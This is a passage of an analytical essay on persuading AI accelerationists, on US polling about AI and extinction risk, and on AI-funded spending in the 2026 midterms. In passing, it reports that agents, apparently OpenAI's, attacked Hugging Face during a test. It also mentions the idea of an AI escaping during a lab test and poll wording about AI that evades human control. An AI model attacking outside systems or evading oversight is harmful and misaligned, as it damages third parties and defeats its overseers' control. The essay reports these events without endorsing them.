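2. Before anyone talks to Samin, they privately give their p(doom), say whether they call themselves accelerationists, and say whether they would support a law requiring safety tests before companies release powerful AI.
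3. The researcher randomly picks 15 to talk to Samin that evening. The other 15 will talk to him a month later.
4. After two weeks the researcher sends all 30 the same questions. She also gives each person $20 to split between an AI safety charity and a group that develops open-source AI.

They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a changed mind, such as newly supporting the law or at least doubling one's p(doom). If 75% of the first group met that standard and 15% of the second did anyway, 15 people in each group would give the test a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the payments would total $600. If the conversations raised the share only from 15% to 35%, the test would need about 70 people in each group. An accelerationist could run the same test at a meeting of AI safety researchers.

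### How many accelerationists are there?

Before spending money on persuading e/accs, a campaigner might ask whether there are enough of them to matter. In 2026, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wondered whether the movement barely existed. She had seen *The AI Doc*, in which Verdon seemed to get more screen time than any other optimist, and had just discussed which accelerationists another documentary should interview. She could think of very few notable ones, and the three or so she had spoken to each had different, unusual views. Some seemed to hope AI would replace people, while others thought it was safe because it would improve slowly.

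Grace suspected that journalists wanted a colourful opponent for AI safety and that trolls enjoyed playing the part. She thought the more important opposition might be someone who works at OpenAI and has heard a little about the risk but never thought about it. One reader replied that e/acc had been a brief meme, "which died". Another said it was real but existed mostly online.

Nobody seems to have counted accelerationists. An ordinary poll wouldn't help much, because if one American in a thousand used the label "e/acc", a sample of 3,000 would include about three of them. It would also miss people who oppose slowing AI down but have never heard of the term. One writer argued in 2026 that the movement had faded because AI had become ordinary, so being excited about it no longer set anyone apart. Another suggested that it might have faded because it had got its main demand, an unregulated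 technology industry. In that case its ideas could matter to policy even though few people still use the name.

Debating accelerationists can be worthwhile even if Verdon never changes his mind. Many more people watch a debate than take part, and some of them will be undecided. Campaigners may also learn what an opponent believes. Hotz, for example, accepted the danger but feared tyranny more, which would be hard to guess from his jokes on Twitter. Persuading a wealthy investor can also matter, because one such person can influence policy more than thousands of ordinary voters.

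But public arguments can draw more attention to a small group and lead spectators to treat extinction risk as a contest between tribes. One reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, feared that this was already happening and urged people to correct bad arguments from their own side too. Another advised staying off Twitter altogether. Andreessen doesn't seem to welcome criticism there. According to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, he permanently blocked Patel after Patel published counterarguments to the manifesto.

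A campaigner with limited time would probably do better to talk privately to engineers and investors, whatever they call themselves, than to look for e/accs to debate.

### People who changed their minds

The best-known accelerationist to change his mind is probably Yudkowsky. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to bring about superintelligence sooner, believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. He later decided that intelligence did not guarantee this, and described his mistake in a series of essays in 2008. By his account, he changed his mind over several years, largely by thinking about the problem himself.

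Some people have moved the other way. After watching Hotz debate Yudkowsky, one viewer wrote that he agreed with Hotz by the end. He had expected human-level AI within one to three years and now expected it in closer to ten. He didn't say whether he had become less worried about extinction.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post by a writer at an AI safety organisation, describes a different kind of change. The writer had never been an accelerationist, and had put p(doom) at 5% to 15% without quite believing it. They had found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* increasingly silly, especially the idea of an AI deciding to escape during a laboratory test. The danger first felt real to them because of "the swarm", probably the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The writer's concern could have risen sharply even if their p(doom) estimate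 stayed the same.

Such accounts help show what can change someone's mind, but not how often that happens. People are more likely to write about a dramatic conversion than about an argument that didn't change their minds, and they may misremember what persuaded them. It would still be interesting to hear from the people Samin met at the e/acc event, including anyone he failed to convince.

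## Opinion over time: the effect of messages and the effect of events

The attack on Hugging Face frightened at least one writer who had been unmoved by a book. If events affect the wider public in the same way, campaigners could easily take credit for changes in opinion they did not cause. Checking this requires polls that repeat a question in the same words over time, and Our World in Data notes that such data on AI are rare.

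### Four questions that pollsters have repeated

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series, which tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned than excited. YouGov asks how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list likely causes of human extinction, in a question that doesn't mention AI. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives.

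| Share of Americans | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | – | 46% (spring), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) |
| Name AI unprompted as a cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | – | 7% (December) | 12% (April) | – | – | 34% (August) |
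| Expect more harm than good (Quinnipiac) | – | – | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

Almost all of the rise in concern in Pew Research Center's series came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Overall concern hardly changed in the next three years, although it kept rising among adults under 30.

Concern about extinction changed differently over time. YouGov's starting figure was 46%. Before asking about extinction, its first poll had asked about a proposed pause in AI development and mentioned fears of profound risks, which might have alarmed people. When YouGov removed these and let people answer that extinction was impossible, the result was almost identical. Concern about AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction.

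YouGov (2023) measured concern at 43% that November. It fell to a low of 36% in a YouGov survey a year later, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*. YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen again by June, and YouGov (2026) measured it at 45% in a survey from the end of March to 2 April. The later polls each had about 1,100 respondents, so chance could produce a change of three or four points but is unlikely to explain the rise from 36% to 45%.

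By April 2026, after three years of campaigning, this kind of concern was at about the same level as when it started. This fits Seismic's claim that warnings of extinction had not mobilised people, but concern might have kept falling without the campaigns.

The unprompted measure rose almost fivefold over a similar period. Both results can be right, because someone who always said "somewhat concerned" when a pollster raised the subject may now think of it unprompted. That would be a change in salience more than in belief. The unprompted measure is rough, though, and its latest reading came a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

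Polls on the CAIS statement have not produced a usable trend. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it in June 2023, and the AI Policy Institute found 70% agreement among voters in July. Different samples and wording are a likelier explanation for the gap than an 11-point rise in support within a month. Nobody seems to have polled a comparable national sample on the statement since.

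Rethink Priorities did repeat some other questions. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) describes a survey of about 5,600 adults from February to April 2025. General worry about AI was higher than in 2023, but YouGov found concern about extinction near its lowest level in the same months, so the increase was apparently due to other concerns about AI.

No comparable series tracks AI's rank among national problems. In The Argument's poll, which ended on 3 June 2026, 6% of voters put AI in their top two. A week later, 74% of respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll said AI would become a more important political issue.

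### Safeguards, a ban or nothing

The institute campaigns for regulation, so it has a stake in the results. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It recruited them from online panels that people choose to join, and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points.

Pollsters who ask whether people support a safety rule usually get a yes, because the question doesn't mention the drawbacks the rule might have. The institute tried to avoid this by making most of its questions a choice between two policies, each presented with the strongest objection to it. The questions named drawbacks such as slower innovation and dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

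| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. From the same survey, a campaigner for a ban could say that 63% of voters want one, and an opponent could say that only 21% do. The three pairs show that most voters prefer safeguards to a ban, and a ban to doing nothing.

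Even so, the institute wrote both options. The standards option included guardrails against biological weapons and against AI that evades human control, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. An opponent of regulation would probably have written the second option differently, perhaps by mentioning competition with China.

The AI Policy Institute also varied its wording, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The lowest figure was for national-security tests of the most capable models, and the highest was for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Because many of the questions described different policies, the range doesn't show how much wording alone matters, but it does show that support for oversight didn't depend on one particular phrasing.

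The highest figures in the survey came from a weaker kind of question, which only asked people to agree or disagree. For example, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, but people who accepted only one of those claims had no way to say so. Similarly, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but the question included no explanation of how it would work.

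Among Republicans, 77% chose standards over no regulation, as did 82% of Democrats. These results predate the summer's incidents, so a campaigner who found similar support in October could not assume that the incidents had created it.

### Two calendars

The latest polls followed the attack on Hugging Face in July and two events in September: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, in which 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August.

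| Period | Campaigns and statements | Events | Change in polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to August 2023 | Open letter asking for a pause (March), CAIS statement (May) | ChatGPT spreads, OpenAI releases GPT-4 (March) | Pew: more concerned than excited, up 14 points |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September) | News of suicides linked to chatbots (August), disputes over data centres | Quinnipiac: more harm than good, up 11 points |
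| July to September 2026 | Resignation at Anthropic and calls for a slowdown (September) | Attack on Hugging Face (July) | Reuters/Ipsos: negative effect, up 3 points |

Dates can at least rule out some causes. YouGov's figure for concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, so neither the chatbot-linked suicides that made news in August nor the book published in September can explain that rise. The attack on Hugging Face can't explain any of the recovery to 45%, because the figure had reached that level three months before the attack.

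They can't show which of the remaining causes mattered. In each row of the table, messages and events came together and affected each other. ChatGPT gave people a reason to listen to the CAIS statement, and some of the public warnings in September came from people who had just watched the summer's incidents.

Most people also hear of an event only because somebody tells them about it. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Many of them may have learned of the attack from those calls.

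There may not have been a large change to explain, either. The Reuters/Ipsos poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had about as many, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The Quinnipiac University Poll found no rise since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good. Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Without an earlier poll that used the same question, nobody can tell how much of that 17% was new.

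Everyday grievances could instead explain the longer decline in AI's reputation. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in the year to March. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% after two years of gradual improvement. Axios pointed out in September that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

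### What could separate them

Sometimes news breaks while a poll is in the field. Researchers can then compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after it:

effect of the news = mean answer after − mean answer before

This works if the people surveyed before and after the news are otherwise alike, which pollsters can check by comparing their age, politics and education. People who answer a survey within an hour may still differ in other ways from those who need two reminders. The Politico poll was almost such a study, but it started after Coxon's resignation, so it has no "before" group for that news. If the news had broken halfway through, the poll's 2,064 respondents would have been enough to reliably detect an effect of about 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

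Regional differences can help to isolate the effect of a campaign. Suppose that concern rises from 40% to 50% in towns where a group advertises and from 40% to 47% in similar towns where it doesn't. National news reached both, so the best estimate of the advertising's effect is 10 − 7 = 3 points. Similar towns can be hard to find, however. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports political advertising linked to one AI-funded committee in 36 congressional races, with clusters in states where data centres are concentrated. People there had other reasons to think about AI. A campaign that wanted to measure the effect of its own advertising could choose the towns at random.

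In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people more than once. This rules out the possibility that the second sample was more anxious than the first, and it shows who changed. It can also show whether the 69% who followed the September news became more worried or had been worried all along. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same questions about AI in February and March 2026 and in June and July, with about 1,300 people each time. Interviewing those people again in the autumn would have provided a valuable comparison.

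But if a panel member read about both the attack and the slowdown in one article, researchers still couldn't tell which had changed her opinion. They could reduce that problem by sending members a plain account of either an incident or the leaders' warnings, chosen at random, as soon as possible after the news.

### When leaders disagree

Most people can't assess an argument about superintelligence, so they may rely on what prominent people think. In September 2026 those people disagreed. The heads of several AI companies wanted to slow down, Bernie Sanders wanted a ban, and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, wanted federal action. Trump still backed fast development and rejected a ban on the grounds that America should lead.

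After 2023, YouGov found a gap opening between liberals and conservatives on extinction, roughly as one would expect if people took cues from their own side. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in late September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

However, Democrats were already more pessimistic before the incidents. In YouGov's April survey, 51% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 41% of Republicans. Republicans also don't follow Trump on everything. In the Politico poll, 44% of people on the right wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted it to continue unabated. In the same week, CBS News found that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship.

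Politicians also follow voters, which makes it harder to tell who is influencing whom. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. A poll taken after his announcement might seem to show Texans following their governor, even though opposition was already growing before he spoke.

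An experiment could separate the two by showing people the same sentence in favour of a slowdown and attributing it at random to Trump, an AI executive or nobody.

### Did concern reach the ballot box?

Democrats won the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, and AI played some part. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total of 56%, but for "AI and data centers", which would be a different question.

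CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Voters could name several factors, however, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher than data centres.

Local votes are stronger evidence, because they record a decision about one subject. By one count, restrictions on data centres won 40 of 41 contests, though other trackers give different totals. But these votes are little guide to people's views on extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, local quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed a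 broad distrust of AI and its makers, and a few of these people may have been thinking of extinction.

In the same survey, opponents of data centres favoured Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. But many Democrats had campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view.

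Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won his election easily, spoke of technology magnates who build bunkers while warning that their AI "risks human extinction". The exit-poll results on AI that news outlets reported were about data centres and harm to society, so they can't show whether fear of extinction affected any votes.

### What the AI money advertised

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the election. Leading the Future, whose donors include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation. Public First wanted stricter rules and got much of its money from Anthropic. (It is not the London firm of the same name that ran Politico's poll.)

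The two groups' success rates are a misleading guide to public opinion. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, as did 10 of Public First's 17, according to NDTV Profit. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its support. It also spent over $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds of Florida, who later came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

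The networks fought hardest in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stayed out of the general election as AI became less popular. The Intercept's analysis of election filings, summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

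Safe to Say claims that the two networks spent $175 million on the primaries without running a single advertisement about AI. That sum is more than three times what The Intercept found, and may include money the committees had raised but not spent. The claim that no advertisement was about AI comes from a service that sells messaging advice to AI campaigners. The claim may also not cover Leading the Future's non-profit arm, which can run advertisements about issues rather than candidates.

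If the claim is even roughly right, both networks judged that other subjects would win more votes than AI, though they may have been wrong, since political professionals are poor at predicting what persuades people. The contest between the networks also would not have tested their arguments, because voters who saw the advertisements would have heard neither side's case about AI.
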